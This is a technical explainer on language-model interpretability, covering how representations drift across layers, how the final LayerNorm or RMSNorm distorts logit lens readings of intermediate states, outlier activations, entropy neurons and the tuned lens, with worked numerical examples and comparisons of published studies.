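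A single token can dominate a layer's statistics. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on this effect. If $c$ is the squared length of the first token's state divided by the summed squared lengths of all the others, the strongest direction accounts for at least $c/(c+1)$ of the total squared length. For example, if the first token's state has length 1,000 and 1,000 other tokens' states each have length 1, then $c = 1{,}000$ and the share is at least 99.9%. In Pythia 410M, the first token's dominance appeared abruptly at layer 5 for every input.

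If the outliers in Pythia 12B have the same origin, they could be extreme at only a small share of positions and still dominate its covariance. The covariance comparison would then exaggerate their effect on the logit lens, which decodes each position separately. When a state contains these outliers, they also distort the final normalisation, which is a separate problem from drift.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports outlier values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but a gradual rise to only 30 or 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, however, found very large first-token activations in almost all layers of Llama 3 8B. The results may differ because the studies measured different token positions.

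Researchers disagree about whether models need these extreme values. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. Adding a normalisation step at the end of each attention and feed-forward part reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answer. The outliers formed again inside that channel, which it presents as evidence that they serve a function. Both results would make sense if models can also perform that function by other means. In one of Sun and colleagues' altered models, attention still used the first token as a stable reference point, without the extreme values.

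### Why training allows drift

The usual training objective penalises only errors in the final prediction, so it doesn't require a middle layer to use the output layer's directions. Later layers read the stream through their own weight matrices, which can learn to read information along whatever direction an earlier layer wrote it. If layer 5 writes a fact along direction $a$ and layers 6 to 10 read it from there, another direction $b$ would work as well if all these layers used it and it didn't interfere with anything else. Only the last layers have to write the answer along the directions that the unembedding reads.

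If that is right, two training runs of the same model should agree on the output directions but not necessarily on those used in the middle. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) tested this on 12-layer models with 125 million parameters. After he aligned two models by their output directions, the directions they used to represent concepts were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated sets. He also chose a random set of directions before training and added a loss term that encouraged the first part of the network to use them. The models adopted these directions without any change in performance.

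Oskin argues that staying away from the output directions is also useful, because attention averages vectors from different positions and would blur together any next-token predictions they contained. To test this, he rotated the vectors that attention averages by 10 degrees towards the output directions. This increased the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own rotated vector instead of averaging, the ratio fell to 1.05, so the harm in these trained models comes from the averaging.

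Small models can do without much of this drift. Oskin also trained models to keep every layer readable by the output layer. These models matched ordinary ones on perplexity and two language benchmarks, although the effective number of dimensions in their earlier layers fell from about 25 to 14. Drift may have benefits that those tests miss, and the comparison rests on few runs because only five of the nine ordinary training runs converged.

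When Oskin passed the updates from attention through the output layer, the resulting scores were at angles of 75 to 96 degrees to the model's final scores, and so had little to do with them. He describes the middle layers as working in directions that the unembedding discards, but if taken literally, that is a stronger claim than his measurements support. The stream has 768 entries and the unembedding has 50,257 rows, so few directions, if any, are at right angles to every row and so discarded.

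### Drift in newer models

Measurements on more recent models also show that directions change with depth, but not at a steady rate. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained a correction for each layer of eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, then compared the directions that the corrections at neighbouring layers alter most. The similarity between neighbours rises over roughly the first fifth of the network, stays nearly level for three fifths, and falls over the last fifth as these directions turn towards the unembedding.

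The logit lens's results follow the same pattern. Its top token matches the model's final one at about 1% of positions in the early layers, 3–10% in the middle layers and 30–50% in the last layers. The level stretch may still contain drift, because small changes between neighbouring layers can add up. The method also leaves out information that is already in the right form, because that information needs no correction.

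Henry (2026, *Geometric Evolution Maps*) tracked individual concepts, such as formality and credibility, through 29 models. At each layer, he subtracted the average state for sentences that don't express a concept from the average for matched sentences that do. He then compared the direction of this difference at the start and end of each range of layers where the concept stands out. Across 493 model-concept pairs, the average cosine was 0.285, where 1 means no change. Estimation error cannot explain a change that large, since the noise floor was a cosine of 0.970. The paper is a revision that withdraws several claims from the first version.

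The cosine can also be low when no old information has moved. Suppose the difference between the two averages is (1, 0) at one layer, and later layers add (0, 3) to it. The new difference, (1, 3), has a cosine of 0.32 with the old one, but the original component is unchanged, and a probe fitted to it could still work. Henry also ignores the sign of the cosine, so a complete reversal, as in the two-token example, would count as no change.

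States that are many layers apart can still be similar. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026), a study of model compression, found that early and late layers resemble each other in thirteen models. In Qwen2.5-7B, layers 0 to 2 group with layers 25 to 27. The paper attributes this to the way pre-normalisation networks scale their states, but outliers may also contribute. Sun and colleagues found that this model's outliers appear in layers 3 and 4 and are removed in layers 26 and 27 (numbered from 0, as in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*). Most of the layers in the group therefore either come before the outliers appear or help remove them.

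Model families differ too. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the direction of each layer's update with that of the existing stream. In Llama, some updates point partly against the stream, more so than in Qwen3. In Gemma3-12B, the directions fluctuate from layer to layer instead of changing smoothly. We therefore can't assume that other models drift as smoothly as Pythia 12B.

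A matrix cannot always describe the change between layers. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) summarised the states of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M with 16 components and fitted the change at each layer. A quadratic function fitted better than a linear one at every layer of both models. Some of this nonlinearity may come from the compression. If the full states also change nonlinearly, a matrix and a constant can undo drift only approximately.

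## What does the final normalisation do to a mid-depth state?

The model learned the final normalisation's parameters on last-layer states only. The normalisation changes an early state mainly by rescaling the whole vector, which mostly affects how confident the predictions look, and by reweighting its coordinates, which can also change which token ranks first.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm step by step

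For a state $x$ with $d$ coordinates, the two usual normalisations are

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma+\beta, \qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_i x_i, \quad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2},$$

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}\odot\gamma, \qquad \text{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_i x_i^2}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means coordinate-wise multiplication. The gain $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ each hold one learned number per coordinate. Implementations also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen as models that use RMSNorm. GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT use LayerNorm. If the entries of a state average to zero, the two formulas differ only in the offset. *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* (2026) uses this to convert models from one normalisation to the other.

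Only the division in the final normalisation is nonlinear. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that software can fold the mean subtraction, the gain and the offset into neighbouring weights. The division must remain a separate step because the divisor differs from state to state.

With a gain of 1 everywhere, the state (2, 1, 0, 0) has an RMS of $\sqrt{5/4} \approx 1.12$, so RMSNorm returns (1.79, 0.89, 0, 0). LayerNorm first subtracts the mean, 0.75, then divides by the standard deviation, 0.83, and returns (1.51, 0.30, −0.90, −0.90). The state (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) is ten times smaller, but so are its RMS and standard deviation, so each formula returns the same vector as before.

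Suppose "cat" and "dog" are the only two words, and the unembedding uses the first coordinate as the logit of "cat" and the second as the logit of "dog". Without normalisation, the small state would give "cat" a probability of 52% and the large state would give it 73%. With RMSNorm, both give it 71%, so the lens decodes a small early state as if it were full-sized.

### How much states grow with depth

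Early states are usually smaller than later ones. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the length of a typical state grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, which compounds to a factor of 4.9. In the 12-layer GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a state's entries rises from about 2 after the first layer to nearly 16 after the last. States in OPT models also grow fairly steadily. In some of EleutherAI's models, a group that includes GPT-Neo and Pythia, states shrink in later layers.

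The normalisations inside the network are a likely reason for the growth. Attention and the MLP read a normalised copy of the stream, so their outputs do not depend on its length. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this "layernorm blindness". To erase something from the stream, a layer has to subtract it at its true size, which the normalised copy does not show. It is easier to add something larger, which makes the old content a smaller share of the total.

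The first token of a text is an exception. Baroni and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Medium, the length of its state jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3, and is typically close to ten times that of the states at other positions.

### What an outlier does to the rest of the state

RMSNorm with a gain of 1 always returns a vector of length $\sqrt d$, so one very large coordinate makes the others small. For example, the state (2, 1, 0, 40), whose first two coordinates are the values for "cat" and "dog", has an RMS of about 20, and RMSNorm turns it into (0.10, 0.05, 0, 2.00). The gap between "cat" and "dog" is then 0.05, whereas it would be 0.89 with 0 in place of 40. If the unembedding gives the fourth coordinate no weight, the outlier lowers the probability of "cat" from 71% to 51%, even though it doesn't change the values for "cat" and "dog" in the state before normalisation.

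However, the division cannot change the ranking of tokens. It divides every logit by the same positive number, which only flattens or sharpens the distribution. An outlier can still change the ranking if the unembedding weights its coordinate differently for different tokens, but this would also happen without normalisation.

LayerNorm's offset complicates this because the model adds it after the division, so an outlier does not shrink it. Under LayerNorm, the outlier in the example reduces the gap between "cat" and "dog" from 1.21 to 0.06. If the offset gives "dog" a fixed advantage of 0.1, "cat" scores well above "dog" without the outlier but below it with the outlier. A badly scaled early state in a model with LayerNorm can therefore produce a wrong top token that depends on the offset and hardly on the text. In a model with RMSNorm and no bias in its output layer, a wrong top token must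 have another cause.

*j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a replication attempt posted on LessWrong, tested the Jacobian lens, which multiplies a state by an average derivative before the readout. Only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 prompts, and the post traced this to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions dominating the ranking. The logit lens ranked the relevant tokens far better on the same model, which suggests that the Jacobian lens's estimated matrix caused the failure, not the final normalisation.

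### The gain belongs to the last layer

The gain multiplies each coordinate by a number suited to last-layer states. If a coordinate's typical size relative to the others differs in an early layer, the same gain can give it too much or too little weight.

Suppose that at the last layer the first coordinate tends to be much larger than the others, and the model has learned a gain of 0.2 for it and 1 for the rest. After normalisation and the gain, a last-layer state of (20, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0.40, 0.10, 0, 0), so "cat" still leads. The early state (2, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0.36, 0.89, 0, 0), so "dog" leads. Both states favour "cat" before the gain, and the directions for "cat" and "dog" are the same in both cases; only the relative sizes of the coordinates differ.

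The gain could also make outliers more harmful. If a model cancels its extreme values before the final normalisation, training puts little pressure on the final gain to suppress those coordinates. The lens then applies this gain to middle-layer states that still contain the extreme values.

It is an open question how often a real model's gain reverses a ranking in this way. One could test this by running the lens with and without the gain and counting the positions where the top token changes. But a change would not prove that the gain was the problem, because the unembedding was trained together with the gain and is fitted to states that the gain has scaled.

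### Five ways to normalise an intermediate state

The term "logit lens" refers to more than one computation in the literature. The table gives the main variants for a model with RMSNorm, where $s(h)$ is the RMS of a state $h$, $\gamma$ is the final gain and $\gamma_\ell$ is the gain of a normalisation at layer $\ell$.

| Convention | Reading at layer $\ell$ | A small early state looks |
|---|---|---|
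| Recompute the scale | $W_U(\gamma\odot h_\ell / s(h_\ell))$ | full-sized |
| Freeze the final scale | $W_U(\gamma\odot h_\ell / s(h_L))$ | small |
| Drop the gain | $W_U(h_\ell / s(h_\ell))$ | full-sized |
| Use another layer's normaliser | $W_U(\gamma_\ell\odot h_\ell / s(h_\ell))$ | full-sized |
| No normalisation | $W_U h_\ell$ | small |

Recomputing the scale follows the definition of the lens as the model's output if all later updates were zero. Freezing the scale instead measures how much the content already in the stream contributes to the final logits. Frozen readings have the advantage of being additive, so the difference between the readings at two neighbouring layers is exactly the contribution of the update between them. A recomputed reading can also change because an update lengthened the state, even if the unembedding maps that update to zero.

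The same early state can look decided or undecided depending on whether the lens recomputes the normalisation scale or freezes it at its final value. Suppose a state in GPT-2 small has an eighth of the final spread, and the recomputed lens puts one token 4 logits ahead of its only rival, which gives it a probability of 98%. Ignoring the offset, freezing the final scale divides that lead by eight, to 0.5 logits, and the probability falls to 62%.

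Baroni and colleagues measured how far the two approaches differ for single components. Direct logit attribution, a relative of the logit lens, estimates what one attention head contributes to the output by dividing its update by the frozen final scale and applying the unembedding. The exact effect comes from subtracting the head's update from the last state, recomputing the scale and comparing the logits. In GPT-2 small, the average difference between the estimate and the exact effect was 49% of the average size of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. The 49% figure does not apply to the logit lens, where the two approaches could differ more because the lens removes all later updates at once, while a single head changes the length of the state only a little.

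The plots in *interpreting GPT* dropped the gain, which avoids applying last-layer weights to early states. But the reading at the last layer is then no longer the model's output, so the end of the curve is also slightly wrong.

Using a normaliser from another layer is harder to justify. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied why language models miscount letters in words. They normalised each intermediate state with the model's "corresponding" LayerNorm or RMSNorm, which seems to mean the one belonging to the next attention or MLP step. That normaliser's gain was trained to prepare input for that step, not for the unembedding. Their lens curves track the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct count. Because the gain also changes from one reading to the next, part of any jump in that gap could come from the change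 of normaliser. Their main conclusion, that the last layers suppress correct counts, has separate support from experiments where they replaced states inside the model and examined its real output.

For post-normalisation models, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* uses an extended lens that also removes the offsets of the later layers' normalisations.

### What common libraries do by default

TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, has a function that collects the states of all layers for a logit lens. The function does not normalise them unless the user sets an option, according to TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026), a listing of its source code from June 2026. Multiplying the function's default output by the unembedding therefore gives the result in the last row of the table.

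With the option on, the June 2026 code recomputes the mean and scale for every intermediate state, as long as the collection runs to the final layer. An earlier version of the documentation, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, describes using "cached scale factors" from the original run, which keeps the scale fixed. The same line of code can therefore produce different entropy curves depending on the version installed.

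Both versions include the same worked example, in which a very small model has to complete "Why did the chicken cross the" with "road". The ranks they print for "road" are identical: 4,442 at the embedding, 382 after the first layer, 78 at the input to the seventh and 6 at the end. The ranks should match, because the example leaves out the bias terms and a positive scale cannot reorder tokens. Checking only the ranks would therefore not reveal that the convention had changed.

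The library can also fold the gain into the unembedding matrix and the offset into a separate bias vector. Users can then add that bias or leave it out, and both choices are valid according to the documentation. Leaving it out drops the offset, so the last reading no longer matches the model's output. Many models have no bias vector in the output layer, and *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* notes that such a layer cannot absorb an offset.

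The Tuned Lens library applies the final normalisation itself, so its tutorial on using it with TransformerLens turns off TransformerLens's folding. COAI Research's *02 tuned lens*, a tutorial for another library, also defines the logit lens as the final normalisation followed by the unembedding, but course notes from the Bau Lab at Northeastern University give the formula without normalisation. If a paper reports only that it used "the logit lens", readers cannot tell which convention produced its confidence curves.

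### Entropy and confidence curves

Researchers often plot the entropy of the lens's distribution against depth. Entropy, $-\sum_v q(v)\log q(v)$, is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability and high when it is spread across many. Rescaling the logits changes the entropy whether or not the state contains more evidence for one token, so a falling curve does not necessarily mean that the model is settling on a prediction.

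Outliers can create such a fall under the recomputed lens. In the example with "cat" and "dog", cancelling the outlier raises the probability of "cat" from 51% to 71%, although the evidence stays at 2 against 1. Sun and colleagues found that the last two layers of Qwen2.5 7B cancel the extreme values, so the lens could show a sudden gain in confidence at those layers. The effect should be largest at the few positions where the extreme values occur. An average over all positions would change much less, unless the model also has coordinates that are large at every position.

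If the normalisation scale is frozen, growth in the residual stream affects every position similarly. Early logits are small because early states are small, so entropy starts high and tends to fall as the states grow. Confidence would rise smoothly across layers even if the states only became longer and never changed direction.

The marginal bias and the KL divergence from the final output also depend on the scale, since both compare probabilities. Top-1 agreement, the share of positions where a layer's top token matches the model's final one, depends on the scale only if the model has an offset or an output bias. Reporting top-1 agreement next to the entropy therefore helps show whether a change between layers involves more than scale.

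### Neurons that set confidence through the final scale

Some neurons act through the division in the final normalisation. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined neurons in the last MLP that have unusually large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. Weight decay penalises large weights, so training would be unlikely to keep these weights large if the neurons did nothing.

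The paper explains this through the unembedding matrix, which gives almost no weight to about a dozen of the 768 directions in GPT-2 small's residual stream. The neurons, which the paper calls entropy neurons, write almost entirely into these directions. Their output makes the state longer, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the logits shrink together. As with the 40 in (2, 1, 0, 40), but on a smaller scale, this makes the prediction less confident without changing the order of the logits.

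To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, once with the LayerNorm scale free to respond and once with it held at its original value. The two results differed substantially for six entropy neurons, but not significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For some of the entropy neurons, holding the scale removed most of the effect. The researchers found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, so these neurons occur in models with RMSNorm as well as LayerNorm.

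Baroni and colleagues also confirmed the mechanism by comparing GPT-2 Medium with a version of it without LayerNorm. They identified the same three entropy neurons in both models. Fixing any one of them at its average activation raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm.

Every logit lens reading taken before the last MLP therefore lacks a confidence adjustment that the final output contains. Stolfo and colleagues found, for example, that entropy neurons make the model less sure of its prediction on repeated text, so a lens applied just before the last layer could show more confidence than the model ends up with. The adjustment concerns only the last step and barely changes the ranking of tokens, so it cannot explain the unreadable tokens in the first half of a network.

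### Language models without LayerNorm

Researchers could study a model's layers without this complication if the model worked without the division. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, produced such a version of GPT-2 small. He replaced the standard deviation of each state with a constant, the average over a sample of texts. This seemed feasible because the standard deviation at a given layer varies little between texts, except at the first token and the end-of-text marker.

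Making the replacement everywhere at once broke the model, and its loss stayed above 20 or became undefined. Heimersheim therefore removed the normalisations one at a time and trained the model a little after each removal. He removed the final normalisation after all the others, and then removed the special treatment of first tokens and end-of-text markers. The process took about 500 million tokens. The best version reached a loss of 3.000 on the OpenWebText dataset, compared with 2.966 for a copy he trained further in the same way but with LayerNorm.

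Baroni and colleagues extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, adding a loss term that encouraged states at different positions to have a similar spread. On a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with LayerNorm. On the unfiltered Pile, the largest model's average loss rose to 130, although its median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original. Baroni and colleagues attribute the high average to extreme overconfidence on a few sequences. A plausible reason for the overconfidence is that the model no longer has the final normalisation, which limits the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding and therefore the size of the logits.

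The models without LayerNorm were overconfident in general. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the output fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened. The loss of the entropy neurons probably explains part of this, but Baroni and colleagues think the increase in overconfidence is too large for that to be the only cause.

Heimersheim concludes that freezing the scale in an ordinary model probably does not hide important behaviour, since the network adapts to a frozen scale fairly easily. Entropy neurons are an exception, because freezing the scale hides the mechanism by which they work. A network may also be able to adapt to a frozen scale even if it was using the original mechanism.

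### How much of the late-layer bias comes from normalisation?

No published experiment appears to have measured how much of the logit lens's error comes from the final normalisation. The main results of the two papers on removing LayerNorm do not include a layer-by-layer comparison of the logit lens with and without it. Belrose and colleagues do not separate normalisation from drift either. Their translator can compensate for a shifted mean, a rotated direction and an ill-fitting gain at once, so its improvement over the logit lens reflects their combined effect.

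In an RMSNorm model without an output bias, the division doesn't change the ranking of tokens, so it can't cause errors in the top token. Those errors must come from drift, missing information or the gain. In LayerNorm models such as GPT-Neo and BLOOM, the division may have some effect on the top token because of the offset. The division can also cause errors in confidence, which could account for an unknown part of GPT-Neo's marginal bias of 4 to 5 bits.

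The closest thing to a direct test comes from image-generating models. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) fed intermediate states into the image-drawing part of several models to test whether the picture showed the concept in the state. With only the final RMSNorm applied, the score was 0.140. The normalised vectors were much too short for where the paper inserted them, in one model only 8% to 10% of the usual length. Adjusting their length and adding the usual average vector raised the score to 0.183. The paper's own lens, which uses the same length but a different direction, scored 0.467. Direction therefore accounted for most of the difference in these models, but the proportions may not hold for the logit lens, because it ranks a vocabulary and these models draw pictures.

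Researchers could run a similar test on language models with little compute. They could fit one number per layer that multiplies the logits after the normalisation, then measure how much the lens's error falls. The reduction would estimate the error due to overall scale. Running the ordinary logit lens on a GPT-2 without LayerNorm would be a useful second test, because that model's final step is linear. However, removing LayerNorm also changes the states, so differences from the original GPT-2 could not be attributed to the final step alone. In GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm, for example, the first token's state stays at a length of about 300 to 500 in all layers instead of growing to 3,600.

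Even good experiments may not fully separate the error due to length from the error due to direction, because the two change together. If a state becomes 4.9 times as long, later updates must make up most of the result. If those updates were at right angles to the early state, the cosine between the early and late states would be 1/4.9, or about 0.2. The same updates would then cause both the growth, which the normalisation removes, and the change of direction, which it preserves.

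## How does the tuned lens correct the readout?

The tuned lens applies a learned conversion to an intermediate state before the model's output step, without changing the model's weights. Belrose and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to correct for shifted means and changed directions. *MicroLens* (2026), a tool for inspecting the residual stream, describes it as one of the refined lenses that often detect an idea several layers earlier than the logit lens does.

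### A bias vector and a matrix

The logit lens replaces all later updates with zero. Belrose and colleagues start by replacing them with a learned vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{debiased}}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The vector is the same for every text and position. An obvious choice is the average of the missing updates, $\mu_L - \mu_\ell$, which would give the corrected states the same mean as last-layer states. Training may produce a different vector, because it optimises the prediction after normalisation rather than the match between means.

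Adding a constant moves every state by the same amount and leaves the differences between states as they were. If those differences lie along directions that the output layer reads as something else, the lens also needs a matrix $A_\ell$ to turn them:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\, N(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The matrix and the vector together are the translator for layer $\ell$. If the matrix is the identity and the vector is zero, the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens.

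In the earlier two-token example, the output layer reads token A from the first coordinate and token B from the second, but an early layer stores A as (3, 1) and B as (4, 0). The logit lens ranks A first for both. A translator that swaps the coordinates and then adds (0, −3) repairs this:

| Token stored | State | After the swap | After the bias | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
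| A | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | 73% | 27% |
| B | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 1) | 27% | 73% |

This translator needs both the swap and the bias. With only the swap, both states favour B, and with only the bias, both favour A. Changing the bias would not remove the need for the swap, because whatever its value, the state for B would still favour A by 2 logits more than the state for A does.

A different matrix could manage without a bias, though. The two entries add up to 4 in both states, so subtracting three quarters of their sum has the same effect as subtracting 3. The matrix

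$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1/4 & -3/4 \end{pmatrix}$$

does the swap and the subtraction at once, and sends (3, 1) to (1, 0) and (4, 0) to (0, 1). It uses a constant feature of the states as a hidden bias term, and would fail on a layer where the sum is not constant.

A translator can also compensate for a gain that doesn't suit early states. In the earlier example, the final gain of 0.2 on the first coordinate made the logit lens wrongly rank "dog" above "cat" for the early state (2, 1, 0, 0). A translator that multiplies the first coordinate by 5 before the normalisation puts "cat" back ahead.

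The translator applies the same matrix and vector at every position. It receives only one state at a time, so unlike attention, it cannot retrieve information from earlier words in the text.

### Confidence has to be a direction

The two-token example leaves out the final normalisation, which in a real model comes after the translator and discards the length of its output. Doubling both $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ therefore has no effect on the prediction. Only the direction of the translated state matters, so that direction determines how confident the prediction is as well as which tokens it favours.

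With RMSNorm and a gain of 1, the translated states (1, 0) and (10, 0) both give A a probability of 80%. To lower this to 65%, the translator has to output something like (2, 1), which points partly towards B. In a wider stream, it can instead add a component that the unembedding ignores. If that component is a third coordinate, (1, 0, 0) gives A 85% and (1, 0, 2) gives it 68%. Entropy neurons lower a model's confidence in the same way.

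The bias vector also makes the length of the original state matter again. Take the identity matrix and a bias of (0, 0, 2):

| State | Translated state | Logit lens, probability of A | Tuned lens, probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0, 2) | 85% | 52% |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | 85% | 68% |
| (10, 0, 0) | (10, 0, 2) | 85% | 85% |

The logit lens produces equally confident predictions from all three states. The tuned lens can produce a less confident prediction from a short state if short states go with uncertain predictions in the training data.

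### Training on the model's own predictions

Belrose and colleagues train each translator to reproduce the model's final output. If $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is the model's final distribution after text $x$ and $q_\ell(\cdot \mid x)$ is the tuned lens's distribution at layer $\ell$, training looks for

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q_\ell(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

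The target is a soft label, which gives a probability for every token instead of one correct answer. The derivative of the loss with respect to the lens's logit for token $v$ is $q_\ell(v) - p(v)$, so each training step raises the logits of tokens to which the lens assigns too little probability and lowers the logits of those to which it assigns too much.

Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the lens gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With the model's probabilities as the soft label, training pushes the lens's three logits by +0.4, +0.1 and −0.5. If the target were instead the actual next token, and that was the second one, the pushes would be −0.2, +0.8 and −0.6, moving the lens away from the token the model prefers.

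The main argument for soft labels is that training on the actual words, as with probes, would reward a translator for extracting information that the model never uses. For example, a lens that showed "billion" where GPT-2 wrongly predicted a comma would match the text but misrepresent GPT-2's prediction. Soft labels are also less noisy, since each position supplies the model's full distribution instead of a single word drawn from many possible ones. However, the translator may still do some of the later layers' work itself, because that can also bring its output closer to the model's final output.

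Minimising the loss should also reduce marginal bias. If the lens could add a separate constant to every token's logit, the best constants would make the average of $q_\ell(v) - p(v)$ zero for each token, eliminating the marginal bias. The translator's bias vector can approach this result but not quite reach it, because it acts before the normalisation and has fewer entries than there are tokens (1,600 for 50,257 tokens in the largest GPT-2).

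### The 2023 training recipe

Each translator starts as the identity, so training begins from the logit lens. Training runs for 250 steps of stochastic gradient descent with momentum, using $2^{18}$ tokens per step, or about 65.5 million tokens in total. The learning rate starts at 1.0 and falls linearly, and the weight decay is 0.001. If the translator is written as the identity plus a correction, as in the later work of Lombardo and colleagues, weight decay shrinks the correction and pulls the lens towards the logit lens wherever departing from it would not improve the fit to the data.

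Where possible, Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens on one part of the validation set from the model's own pretraining data and evaluated it on another part. For GPT-2 and BLOOM, which have no public validation sets, they used the Pile's validation set.

Keeping the model's unembedding also saves many parameters. Earlier work on image classifiers had trained a new output layer for every depth. In the largest GPT-2, a new unembedding would need $50{,}257 \times 1{,}600$, or about 80 million, parameters per layer, while a translator needs about 2.6 million. Over 48 layers, the new unembeddings would total 3.9 billion parameters, more than twice the model's own 1.5 billion or so, and the translators would total 123 million. Belrose and colleagues also found that a new unembedding took considerably more steps and larger batches to train, and often ended with worse perplexity.

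### What changed on Pythia, GPT-NeoX and BLOOM

The original evaluation used a random sample of 16.4 million tokens for each model. For the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth. Its perplexity curves also varied less between models. These models share an architecture and training data, so the greater variation under the logit lens probably comes at least partly from differences in how well the readout happens to fit each one.

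The tuned lens starts as the logit lens and is then trained on 65 million tokens, so some improvement was to be expected. But Belrose and colleagues measured perplexity on text they hadn't used for training, and against the actual next word instead of the model's output, so the gain isn't simply a better fit to the training target.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" compares the translator with nostalgebraist's extended lens, which keeps the last transformer layer. The paper evaluates the logit lens and the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M, each with and without that layer. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity in both cases. If the last layer did the same job as a translator, adding a translator would help little once the layer was in place, so the translator corrects errors that the last layer does not.

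The tuned lens also had a significantly lower marginal bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the passage where the logit lens showed nothing interpretable before layer 21, the tuned lens produced readable predictions much earlier.

Lombardo and colleagues have since trained lenses of this type on 226 million tokens for their eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models. In the two 32-billion-parameter models, the lens ranked the model's final token first at about 20% of positions from layer 1, in vocabularies of roughly 100,000 tokens. The logit lens almost never did so at that layer. The researchers take this as evidence that the prediction is present from the start in directions the unembedding does not read. That is probably true of some positions, but a lens can also match the final output fairly often by favouring common words.

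Lower perplexity and bias show that the tuned lens predicts the model's output better than the logit lens does. Only causal tests can show whether it relies on the same directions as the model.

### From LLaMA to Vicuna

Developers often fine-tune a base model, for example into a chat assistant, and the tuned lens would be much less convenient if each fine-tuned version needed its own translators. Belrose and colleagues tested whether translators transfer from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. They combined LLaMA's translators with Vicuna's unembedding and compared this lens with one trained directly on Vicuna. They trained both lenses on RedPajama, an open replication of LLaMA's training data.

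On RedPajama text, the copied translators increased the KL divergence from Vicuna's output by at most 0.3 bits per byte. They made no significant difference on Anthropic's Helpful Harmless conversations. They also did much better than the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning barely affects the representations that the tuned lens uses.

The worst case of 0.3 bits per byte is around 1.2 bits per token, since an English token is about four bytes long. The lens trained on Vicuna also had an advantage on RedPajama, because its training used both that model and that kind of text. The advantage disappeared on the conversations, which weren't in either lens's training data. The test covers only one pair of models from 2023, and a heavier fine-tune could change the representations more.

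*Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability* (Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni, 2026) also reports that its lenses for OLMo, Qwen and Gemma models transferred robustly to the instruction-tuned versions.

### Least-squares maps

At about the same time as the tuned lens, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, proposed a cheaper correction. They recorded pairs of states from the same position at two layers, $\ell$ and $m$, and used linear regression to find the matrix that minimises

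$$\sum_s \big\|A\,h_\ell^{(s)} - h_m^{(s)}\big\|^2.$$

When $m$ is the last layer, the resulting map acts as a translator, but the method can also map a state to any other later layer. The map has no separate bias vector, so any constant has to come from a direction whose value hardly varies, as in the two-token example.

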